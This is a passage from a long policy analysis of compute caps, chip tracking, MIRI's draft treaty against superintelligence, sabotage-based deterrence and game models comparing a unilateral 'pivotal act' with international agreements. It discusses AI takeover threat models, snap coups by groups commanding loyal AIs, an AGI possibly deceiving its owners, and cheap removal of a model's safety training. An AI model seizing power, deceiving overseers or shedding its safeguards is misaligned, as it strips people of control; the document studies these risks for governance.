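| 1,000 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 5.4 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
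| 1 | 9.6 years | 5.9 years | 3.8 years |

The last row is close to the point at which *The Closing Window* expects compute controls to become infeasible, when a single consumer GPU is enough. At that point "GPUs are everywhere" would be a good argument. If governments relied on satellites alone, they could lose control within about fifteen months even at the slowest rate, several years before the 10²⁴ cap became too high. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but owners who try to hide a site may be able to conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

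A developer could also spread one training run over many places. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would have the same total power as a single site that satellites can find. The slow links between the sites would delay training, as in the example of the chips that communicate slowly outside their group. But if a new training method needed to exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the exchanges in that example would take less than four days instead of five years. Regulators could slow the links further, but that would disrupt a greater amount of lawful work.

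In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) therefore consider tracking chips more promising than looking for buildings. Inspectors would locate the existing chips once, then follow each new one from the factory to a monitored site. If that worked, hidden sites could not grow after the controls began.

Smugglers would still have any chips the first count missed. Of about 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for. Far fewer would be enough to exceed the cap. Rewards for whistleblowers could reduce the number of untraced chips, particularly at large sites with many employees, but only a few people may know about a container of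 100 chips.

### Computation after training

A cap on training does not limit what people do with a model they already have, and it can't undo the copying of a dangerous model. Changing an existing model can also be cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and 200 dollars.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. An H100 working at a tenth of its top speed could generate 500 tokens a second, so 1,000 of them could run 50,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. Satellites can't reliably detect a site that small. Developers can also get better results from a model that complied with the training cap by letting a copy work longer on each problem.

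Some proposals try to deal with this. The strictest one in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison adds a cap of 10²³ operations on further training of an existing model, and would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Two others limit how many operations a cluster may perform per second, which restricts running a model as well as training it. Their limits are equivalent to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, so neither would ban the site with 50,000 copies outright. But one also requires a licence from about 100 H100s, which would cover that site, and the other from about 1,000, which is roughly the site's size. An owner who wanted to keep the site secret would not apply for a licence, so inspectors would still have to find it.

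Specialized models are even harder to cover. Training AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding program, took fewer than 10²³ operations, less than any of the proposed caps on training runs. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls can't cover such small models and that governments need other rules for them. This limits how much compute controls can help against engineered diseases, for example, but it is less of a problem for a policy aimed at general systems that could overpower humanity.

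### Slowing the algorithms as well

By taking away much of researchers' compute, the cap would probably slow the improvement of algorithms and so reduce *g*, which the calculations so far keep at its old value. Researchers find better algorithms partly by trying many designs and enlarging the ones that work, and some effects appear only in large models.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a model of AI research that gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It assumes that four times as much research compute makes progress twice as fast, so the pace rises with the square root of compute. It also assumes that more capable AI systems speed up research, an effect that would stop growing if developers stopped building better ones. If the square-root rule applies to algorithms, dividing research compute by four would halve ln(*g*) and double how long the cap lasts.

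| Original *g* | Research compute unchanged | Cut to a quarter | Cut to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 years | 11 years | 57 years |
| 6 | 3.5 years | 6.9 years | 35 years |
| 16 | 2.2 years | 4.5 years | 22 years |

The square root is an assumption, and the last column depends on it heavily. There are reasons to expect less benefit. Researchers who can't build larger models may put more effort into efficient ones, and a few chips are enough for many experiments. People can also have ideas without any chips. A government could forbid certain research, but it would then have to control people and publications, which it can't count or track as it does hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much such bans would slow the fall in the compute that a dangerous system needs.

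Yudkowsky's exception in item 4 requires a halt to progress in both hardware and software. Controls on chips could achieve most of the hardware halt and some of the software halt. He thinks human science might need a hundred years to solve alignment. For a cap of 10²⁴ to last that long, *g* would have to fall to about 1.06, an improvement of 6 percent a year, but the slowest published estimate of *g* is 3. So compute controls alone can delay the danger, probably by two to ten years if the cap is strict and inspectors find nearly all the chips. They could end it only if research on more efficient algorithms also nearly stopped, or if people used the delay to make later systems safe.

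## International agreements and deterrence instead

A government can cap computing power only where it can enforce the cap, so a worldwide cap needs an agreement among states or some other way to make them all comply. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that people could not stop every other developer by themselves. He and MIRI have since begun asking governments to do this.

### From the list to a treaty

In his March 2023 essay for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down every large GPU cluster in the world. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that reduced the risk of large training runs. He did not expect them to agree, and wrote that if policy changed that much, he and his partner would tell each other "that a miracle happened".

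MIRI worked mainly on technical alignment research until mid-2023, when it changed course, according to its policy research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons. The staff had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to halt work on the most capable systems for a very long time. MIRI was somewhat encouraged that policymakers had begun to discuss extinction more often and more seriously.

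Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI now wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent a misaligned AI from destroying humanity. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended this research.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Two months later, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft of the agreement they wanted states to sign. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

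### What the draft would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence as an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce one, the paper would have states ban the steps that lead towards it and treat any unauthorized development above the draft agreement's limits as an attempt to build it.

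| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors on the site consent in writing |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in a declared and monitored building |
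| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Banned |

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the limit on training. At the efficiency of a typical large run, 16 of these chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an owner who stays below the limit can't easily train a forbidden model in secret. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

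By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models from several developers were already above the training limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using these models, since no inspector could recall every copy. The separate limit on further training is meant to keep developers from making them much more capable. A technical body could also grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

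Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it. They argue that governments would eventually have to monitor home computers too, even if algorithms improved only threefold a year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate. Compute controls alone would give little warning of another such invention.

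Governments may be able to enforce the research ban by keeping track of the people who could break it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research. Governments would rely on interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers to verify compliance. Inspectors at permitted training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would show that somebody had done forbidden research. Tracking this group is more plausible than policing a whole scientific field, though one researcher with a good idea and a few chips would be hard to detect.

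### Who would check, and who would enforce it

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. Both would have to agree before the council did anything new, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to distrust each other, so the agreement would let each spy on the other's AI projects with satellites and other means.

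Every member would have 120 days to find its large clusters, move them into declared buildings and submit a register of the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

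The vetoes could block lasting cuts to the training limits, which have to come down if algorithms improve despite the research ban. The head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. A government that had found a use for slightly larger models could refuse.

States that stayed outside the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members would promise to help stop dangerous projects in those states, or at least not to obstruct efforts to stop them. The coalition would respond to violators first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt their projects, for example by disabling the chips.

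Sanctions would probably be too slow. Suppose again that a fatal system takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that a state holding a million H100s in monitored buildings expels the inspectors. If it could connect all the chips efficiently, it would finish training in about 15 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Destroying the chips and the factories might mean a violator needed a decade or more to rebuild them, but it would also deprive people of the safe uses of AI, so they chose to keep the chips and rely on verification and political will. The million-chip example suggests that states would have to be ready to sabotage or attack the site immediately.

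Much of the text is modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Four failures in half a century are tolerable for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues think a single failure to prevent superintelligence could kill everyone, so their agreement would need a better record than its main precedent.

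The restrictions would have no fixed end. Governments might lift them once alignment researchers had several years of success, specialists agreed that the methods worked, and states had set up a jointly monitored project to develop AI cautiously. This could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement might not last that long, and that leaders may have to choose between the risk of a hidden project and the risk of building superintelligence themselves.

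### What is left of the requirement claim

It is unclear whether MIRI still believes item 6, the claim that someone must perform a pivotal act with a powerful aligned AI. If nothing less than a worldwide shutdown is enough, as Duleba wrote, then no developer is going to save the world with its own AI. But in the December 2024 update that demanded action from governments, MIRI also recommended *AGI Ruin* to readers who wanted a longer explanation of the danger, so it evidently still stood by most of the list. MIRI also reworded item 6 to describe what "success in AI alignment means" rather than what "we need" to do. That change would be consistent with MIRI keeping its standard of success but no longer expecting anyone to meet it in time.

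A defender of the list could reply that the claim was always conditional, and that someone needs a pivotal AI only if governments fail to stop the other developers. Item 4 does contain an exception for a complete worldwide halt. MIRI's own explanation also fits, because it reported new estimates of the odds and no new theory of the danger. Suppose its staff had once given a pivotal AI a 5 percent chance of success and a treaty 1 percent, and later changed these to 1 and 3 percent. They would switch to the treaty while still expecting it to fail. (MIRI has published no such figures.)

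The word "always" is too strong, though. In item 6 Yudkowsky didn't make the need for a pivotal act depend on what governments do, and he began item 4 by denying that people could just decide not to build AGI. In 2021 he had told Ngo that monitoring strict enough to work was politically infeasible. If his claim was conditional on governments failing, he wrote as though he already knew they would.

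One could also call the treaty itself a pivotal act, with governments in the place of the developer. MIRI encouraged this interpretation in 2024 when it described the effort it hoped for as a huge project to end the acute risk period. A lasting halt would probably count in Arbital's broad sense, but it would not satisfy item 6, which calls for an AGI. Anyone who calls the treaty a pivotal act has therefore given up the claim that the act requires a powerful AI. The halt would also only suspend the acute risk period, since somebody would still have to solve alignment, or find another safe way forward, before the restrictions could end.

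The evidence best fits a change in strategic judgment. MIRI still predicts that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone and that rivals would catch up with any single developer that stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps two years. These figures are close to those in the list.

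However, they disagree with the list about what people can do. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it immediately, and that states lack only the political will. If they are right, the claim that only a powerful AI can stop the other developers is purely a forecast about politics.

They wrote that in November 2025 and warned that waiting would weaken the plan. The draft mainly limits training. Once someone has trained an AI that can do much of the work of AI research, states would also have to control how people run it, which takes far more intrusive inspections. By late 2026 the head of Anthropic was asking for legal limits on AI that builds its successors. An agreement signed in 2027 might therefore need stricter rules than the draft has.

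### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

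The reasoning starts with the fears of a state that is behind. A rival that builds and controls a superintelligence may be able to impose its will on everyone else, and if the rival loses control, everyone may die. Either prospect gives the state that is behind a strong motive to sabotage the project first. It could hack the computers, recruit an insider, damage the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The rival knows this, so it has less reason to begin.

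Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as a situation that may soon exist whether anyone wants it or not, and suggest ways to keep it stable. They say they are not advocating attacks. They propose that states make clear in advance which projects would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their work to avoid panic. They contrast MAIM with a pivotal act that melts all GPUs, because MAIM relies on abilities states already have. They hope the threat alone will be enough.

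If MAIM worked, it would be a counterexample to the requirement claim, since no one would need an aligned AGI to stop the rest. A simple model shows how well it would have to work. Let *G* be what a state gains if its project succeeds, *C* what it loses if rivals wreck the project, and *s* the chance that they wreck it in time. If the project would otherwise be certain to succeed, the threat deters the state only when

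*s* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)

In nuclear deterrence *C* is enormous, because the attacker loses its own cities, so even a small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter it. Under MAIM the state may lose only some buildings and chips. If victory is worth ten times as much as the project, rivals need a 91 percent chance of wrecking the project in time, and if victory is worth a hundred times as much, they need 99 percent. The required chance falls if the state doubts that its project would succeed or fears losing control of its own AI, so deterrence works better on governments that take the danger seriously.

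Sabotage can prevent a catastrophe even when the threat of it deters nobody. But if rivals stop nine attempts in ten, there is still a 41 percent chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over an arms race but raises several objections to MAIM. One is that deterrence would probably slow AI down without halting it permanently, because it could hold back the most advanced projects while smaller ones continued. Yudkowsky describes this difficulty in item 4. Foreign spies would also miss many of the smaller projects. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply in part with a second policy, keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. That policy has the same weaknesses as other compute controls.

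A more serious objection is that if states protected their projects well enough against hackers and saboteurs, only missiles could stop them, and a state would have to choose between accepting its rival's superintelligence and bombing a nuclear power. *Superintelligence Strategy* answers that mutual threats can discourage escalation, as they did in the Cold War, if states maintain them carefully. Clear warnings and remote data centres would help but wouldn't remove the problem, because a government could still doubt that its rival would risk nuclear war to destroy a data centre.

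States also have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but a training run looks much the same from outside whether it will produce a better chatbot or a superintelligence. A treaty like MIRI's draft could help by banning runs above 10²⁴ operations, placing inspectors on site, and making the chips' locations known to everyone. That would raise *s* and make a mistaken attack less likely. The draft in turn depends on a credible threat to disable a violator's chips. MIRI's policy agenda accordingly treats a "Threat of Sabotage" as one possible future and considers which agreements would make it more stable.

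### What governments and companies did in 2026

Critch had predicted that outsiders would help regulate AI once they saw surprising evidence of what it could do. In 2026 they saw AI agents break into other organizations' computers. By the end of the year, presidents, legislators and company directors were talking about limits on AI, but very few of those limits had become law.

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord does not rule out regulation but consists largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. Ignoring it would embarrass a company but would not be illegal. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

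The same month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, but they made no commitment to slow down (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

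A week after Bessent's speech, the public still didn't know who would staff the warning channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely example was an AI agent that gained unauthorized access to websites in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that the present relationship allows.

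Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that neither government put this in a written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Even a written promise about weapons would not restrict what companies train.

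That week the US government used its legal powers against China instead. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent defends the American lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. This argument for racing would be hard to reconcile with MIRI's draft, under which the United States would give up its lead.

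The AI companies also announced limits. Amodei, who had called in September for the industry to control its pace, published another essay on 30 November. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. He also said Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards at each new level.

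The best open models trailed the leaders by four months, so a six-week delay, about a third of that gap, does little unless others join in. The next day Jeff Bezos presented Ergo, a new Amazon model that anyone can download and modify. Altman and Brockman said that shared standards were essential to keep careful developers from falling behind, a worry close to Yudkowsky's in item 4.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech to the Senate. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he will bring the bill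 back in January, and that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities amount to superintelligence. MIRI's draft limits operations and chips, which inspectors can count without waiting for that decision.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | Nobody |
| US–China dialogue and warning channel | Agreed, with few working details public | Nobody |
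| Human control of military decisions | Reported by officials, with no written text | No AI developer |
| US limits on chip exports and rentals | Binding on companies under US law | Chinese developers, in part |
| Anthropic's delay | The company's own decision | Anthropic, for at least six weeks |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | A bill awaiting reintroduction | US developers, if Congress passed it |
| MIRI's agreement | A draft that no state has adopted | All developers, if states enforced it |

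### Whether a halt is still unthinkable

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that every pivotal act he knew of was outside the Overton window and would stay there. He still seems to be right about acts like burning all GPUs with an AI. No government is openly planning one, and a company that openly planned one would alarm all the others. But members of Congress have called for a ban on superintelligence. Senator Sanders demanded one on the Senate floor, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has said that a ban and an urgent pause must be Congress's top priority. Sanders added "Call me a radical", so he knew the demand would sound radical to some listeners, but he could make it and remain a prominent politician.

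In 2022, a member of DeepMind's alignment team predicted that most of the world would oppose a small group's attempt to build AGI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll from that month's elections in which more than half of American voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This is weak support for the prediction, because the question also covered data centres, which people may dislike for reasons unrelated to extinction. The result also doesn't show that a majority favours a ban.

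Even if the United States passed the ban, it would not be a pivotal act by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would delay the danger by about six months unless China and others did the same. An international ban remains much further from ordinary politics than a US one. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and the talks with China cover accidents and weapons but not limits on what either side may build.

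Yudkowsky underestimated how quickly mainstream politicians would come to discuss stopping AI. But the claim that a pivotal act is required depends on what governments do, and no government has yet accepted a binding limit on how capable its own companies' AI may become. The new Congress would find it hard to change that. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a ban and every Democrat voted to override him, they would still need the votes of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

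## Comparing the risks of the two routes

Even if governments are unlikely to stop every AI developer, a pivotal act by one developer may be less likely to succeed. A simple model compares the odds of success for this AI route and the governance route.

Let *a* be the chance that the first powerful AI is aligned, and *b* the chance that the pivotal act then works and its owner doesn't abuse the power behind it. Let *c* be the chance that states reach an agreement in time, and *d* the chance that it holds long enough, meaning until people know how to build powerful AI safely. The governance route has the better odds when

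*cd* > *ab*

Suppose *a* is 5 percent and *b* is 50 percent, so the AI route succeeds 2.5 percent of the time. If an agreement has a 10 percent chance of coming about and a 30 percent chance of lasting, the governance route succeeds 3 percent of the time, which is slightly better but still dismal. The table keeps *b* at 50 percent and shows how likely an agreement must be for the two routes to have equal odds.

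| Chance that the first powerful AI is aligned | Break-even chance of agreement if *d* is 30% | If *d* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 33% | 17% |
| 50% | 83% | 42% |

Pessimism about alignment therefore favours governance, unless it comes with similar pessimism about politics. For someone who gives alignment a 1 percent chance, the AI route looks better only if they give an agreement less than a 1.7 percent chance.

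Christiano made this comparison without the algebra in disagreement 6 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He conceded that the necessary policy change would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving at all. Preferring the AI route, he wrote, "requires extreme confidence about details of the policy situation". He thought that someone who knew much more about government than he did might be justified in being that confident, but he saw no sign that Yudkowsky was.

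This doesn't show that Yudkowsky contradicted himself, because his estimate of the chance of survival already includes the worlds that a treaty saves. He must therefore have thought a successful treaty even less likely than survival. Christiano is disputing the survival estimate and asking what it is based on.

### The case for very low political odds

One answer came from a commenter on an earlier post, from 2022, in which Critch criticized the argument for destroying rivals' hardware. The commenter pointed out that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Banning it should be much easier than banning dangerous AI, because everybody understands why a plague is frightening and nobody stands to make a fortune from the research.

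The same commenter thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude". If the AI route has a 2.5 percent chance, two orders of magnitude less is one in 4,000. With *d* at 30 percent, the chance of an agreement would have to be about one in 1,200. One missing ban can't support a figure that low. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough estimate for cases with little data, puts the chance of success after *n* straight failures at 1/(*n* + 2). Ten failed attempts at comparable bans would give a chance of about 8 percent, and it would take nearly 1,200 failures to reach one in 1,200. AI may be harder to ban than anything before it, but the argument for that has to be based on what is special about AI.

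Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an argument of that kind in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him calling a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also realize that falling months behind could mean staying behind permanently, so each would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would expect the other to do the same. That lowers *d* as well as *c*. However, these governments might also realize that winning could kill them, and Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on which concern influences them more.

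### What else the winner could do

Christiano's other objection in disagreement 6 concerns *b*. In Yudkowsky's examples, a developer gains overwhelming hard power and uses it for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. But the same power would let the developer "arbitrarily dictate a new world order", and Christiano says states would be right to see that as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world covertly, how effectively governments would respond to the possibility, and how toxic the plan is.

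Christiano trusts governments to respond well here, though he also expects that humanity may respond badly to the danger of AI. These views are compatible because a government can be slow to understand an unfamiliar scientific risk and still act quickly against someone trying to replace it. It has police, spies and an army for that purpose, and could raid a laboratory even if it had never managed to regulate chips.

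Another commenter on Critch's post asked what the developer's team would do the day after it melted the GPUs. Every government would treat the team as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. The team would need an AI that could defeat all their armies, and would then have to govern the world or persuade existing governments to cooperate. The commenter doubted that such an AI would be much easier to build safely than a fully aligned one. Someone else suggested that the AI could win people over with propaganda, or release machines that kept destroying GPUs and were very hard to eradicate. The commenter replied that the propaganda would be another way of taking over, and that engineers would design chips that the machines didn't recognize as GPUs.

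If the team did succeed, its own members would be the next danger. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "snap coup" that a group controlling a superintelligence could carry out against any existing political or military authority. It cites Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who warn that a single person could end up with millions of superintelligent AIs helping them seize power. A coup today needs many soldiers and officials to take part or stand aside, and their refusal can stop it. AIs loyal to one person would remove that check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power.

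The same paper describes a route to dominance that needs no coup. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger over time, even when everyone is on the same path. Under exponential growth, the ratio between the leader's size and its rival's would stay constant. Suppose two companies follow the same hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a certain point, and one company is a year ahead. When the leader is nine years from that point, it is 11 percent bigger than its rival. When it is one year away, it is twice as big, and at a tenth of a year away, it is eleven times as big.

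These dangers don't all depend on a pivotal act, since the winner of an ordinary race could also abuse its power. A pivotal act makes them harder to avoid because it gives one group the means to overrule everybody and a reason to do so immediately. Replacing the company with a democratic government would only partly help. *The three main doctrines* also considers a coalition of democracies that gets ahead and presses other countries to give up their own programmes, and warns that political checks at home could not restrain whoever controlled the coalition's AI.

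How much this affects the comparison depends on what counts as success. Suppose the act has a 70 percent chance of working, and its owner then has a 70 percent chance of not abusing the power. If tyranny counts as failure, *b* is 49 percent and the AI route is still at about 2.5 percent, below the 3 percent for governance. If only survival counts, as in the preamble to Yudkowsky's list, *b* is 70 percent and the AI route is at 3.5 percent, above governance. People who agree on every fact can therefore rank the routes differently. An agreement could also end in oppression, since somebody has to monitor the chips, so anyone who counts tyranny against *b* should also count it against *d*.

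### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

Critch's earlier post is mainly about the years before the act. He asks readers to imagine an institution that plans to shut down every other AGI project by hacking it, sending tiny robots to destroy its hardware, running automated media campaigns against it, or threatening to do such things. The institution would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Other organizations would notice and stop cooperating with it.

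He expects trust to break down inside the institution too. As it grew, its members would no longer all know one another, and new employees who questioned the plan would be suspected of wanting to sabotage it. If the institution obtained a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor could stop them or prepare a defence.

People who left would tell others about the plan. A rival that learned of it would have reason to fear for its hardware and, in case the attack went wrong, for its staff. It would also see that only the winner could put its theory of safety into practice. Critch expects this to make developers more desperate and less careful, which would lower *a*. The leak could also lower *c*, because governments would be negotiating limits on companies they suspected of planning to overpower them.

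These are predictions about how organizations behave, and Critch has no example of a developer that adopted such a plan. In 2022 he thought no leading developer had. His reasoning is still plausible, and much of it applies even to developers that mean well.

Critch wants humanity to have some way of destroying hardware in an emergency, and objects only to AGI developers holding it. He thinks an AGI that carried out or even recommended such an attack might be deceiving its owners. A developer would also be judging its own competitors, and after the attack it would own both the weapon and the only AGI left. A public body could hold the equipment under law without running an AGI. It might still misuse the equipment, perhaps against a foreign company that was merely ahead, but it would have much less power than a developer that had carried out a pivotal act.

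### Two models of the race

*Claim*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simple game to show how a credible pivotal act could encourage racing. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. A catastrophe has probability *p* and gives both a payoff of −1. Carrying on as before gives a payoff of 0. A developer gets *W* for building the first safe AI and *L*, which is less than *W*, if the other builds it.

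In one version, the winner's AI immediately takes control of all other AI development, so the world faces only one dangerous launch. If both developers race, each can expect

(1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 − *p*

A developer who drops out while the other continues has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*L* − *p*. This is always less than the expected payoff from racing, so neither will drop out alone, however large *p* is. With *W* = 1, *L* = 0.5 and a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, the expected payoff is −0.825 for racing and −0.85 for dropping out.

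In the other version the winner can't control its rival. If both race, there are two dangerous launches, and the world survives both with probability (1 − *p*)². Mutual racing is then stable only if

*p* < (*W* − *L*)/(*W* + *L* + 2)

With the same values of *W* and *L*, that is about 14 percent. The next table shows which outcomes are stable, meaning neither developer gains by changing its decision alone, and the chance of catastrophe in each.

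| Danger of one launch | The winner can stop its rival | The winner can't stop its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both race: 10% | Both race: 19% |
| 30% | Both race: 30% | One races: 30% |
| 60% | Both race: 60%, or both hold back: 0% | Both hold back: 0% |

The pivotal act helps when a launch is fairly safe, because it prevents the second launch. But if a launch is very dangerous, the prospect of winning everything can sustain a race that would otherwise collapse. Yudkowsky believes that a launch is very dangerous, so the last row fits his assumptions. Mutual restraint is still stable in that row, though, so the developers could avoid the race if they started from restraint and trusted each other to keep to it.

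The post's author had software do the algebra and didn't check it carefully. The conditions above are correct, but the post's claim that mutual restraint never survives the possibility of the other player occasionally racing by mistake is wrong. Restraint survives whenever *p* is greater than *W*(1 − *p*), which in the example means above 50 percent, because each developer is then clearly better off holding back and a small chance of a mistake doesn't change that.

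The version with a pivotal act also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which is false if competition makes developers careless. If the danger is 30 percent when one developer races alone, mutual racing is stable only as long as competition raises the danger to no more than 40 percent. Above that, one of the two developers would do better to drop out. The result that racing is always stable therefore depends on leaving out the carelessness that Critch expects.

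Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for two countries that can each choose a cautious or an accelerated programme. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost *k*, which stands for the added danger. Let *x* be the chance that a cautious country still gets AGI first when the other accelerates. Mutual caution is stable when

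(0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *L*) < *k*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other stays cautious. If this gain is greater than *k*, each country accelerates whatever the other does, even when both would prefer mutual caution. If it is smaller, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the countries have to coordinate on caution.

Suppose *x* is 25 percent and winning is worth 8 units more than losing. Accelerating gains a country 2 units, so a shared harm of 3 units is enough to keep both countries cautious. Now suppose each learns that the other would use AGI to dictate terms, which raises the difference between winning and losing to 20 units. Accelerating now gains a country 5 units, so the same shared harm is no longer enough to keep them cautious. A plan for a pivotal act can therefore destroy an agreement that would otherwise have lasted. By the same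 formula, Aschenbrenner has to assume that governments will value the lead more than they fear the shared danger.

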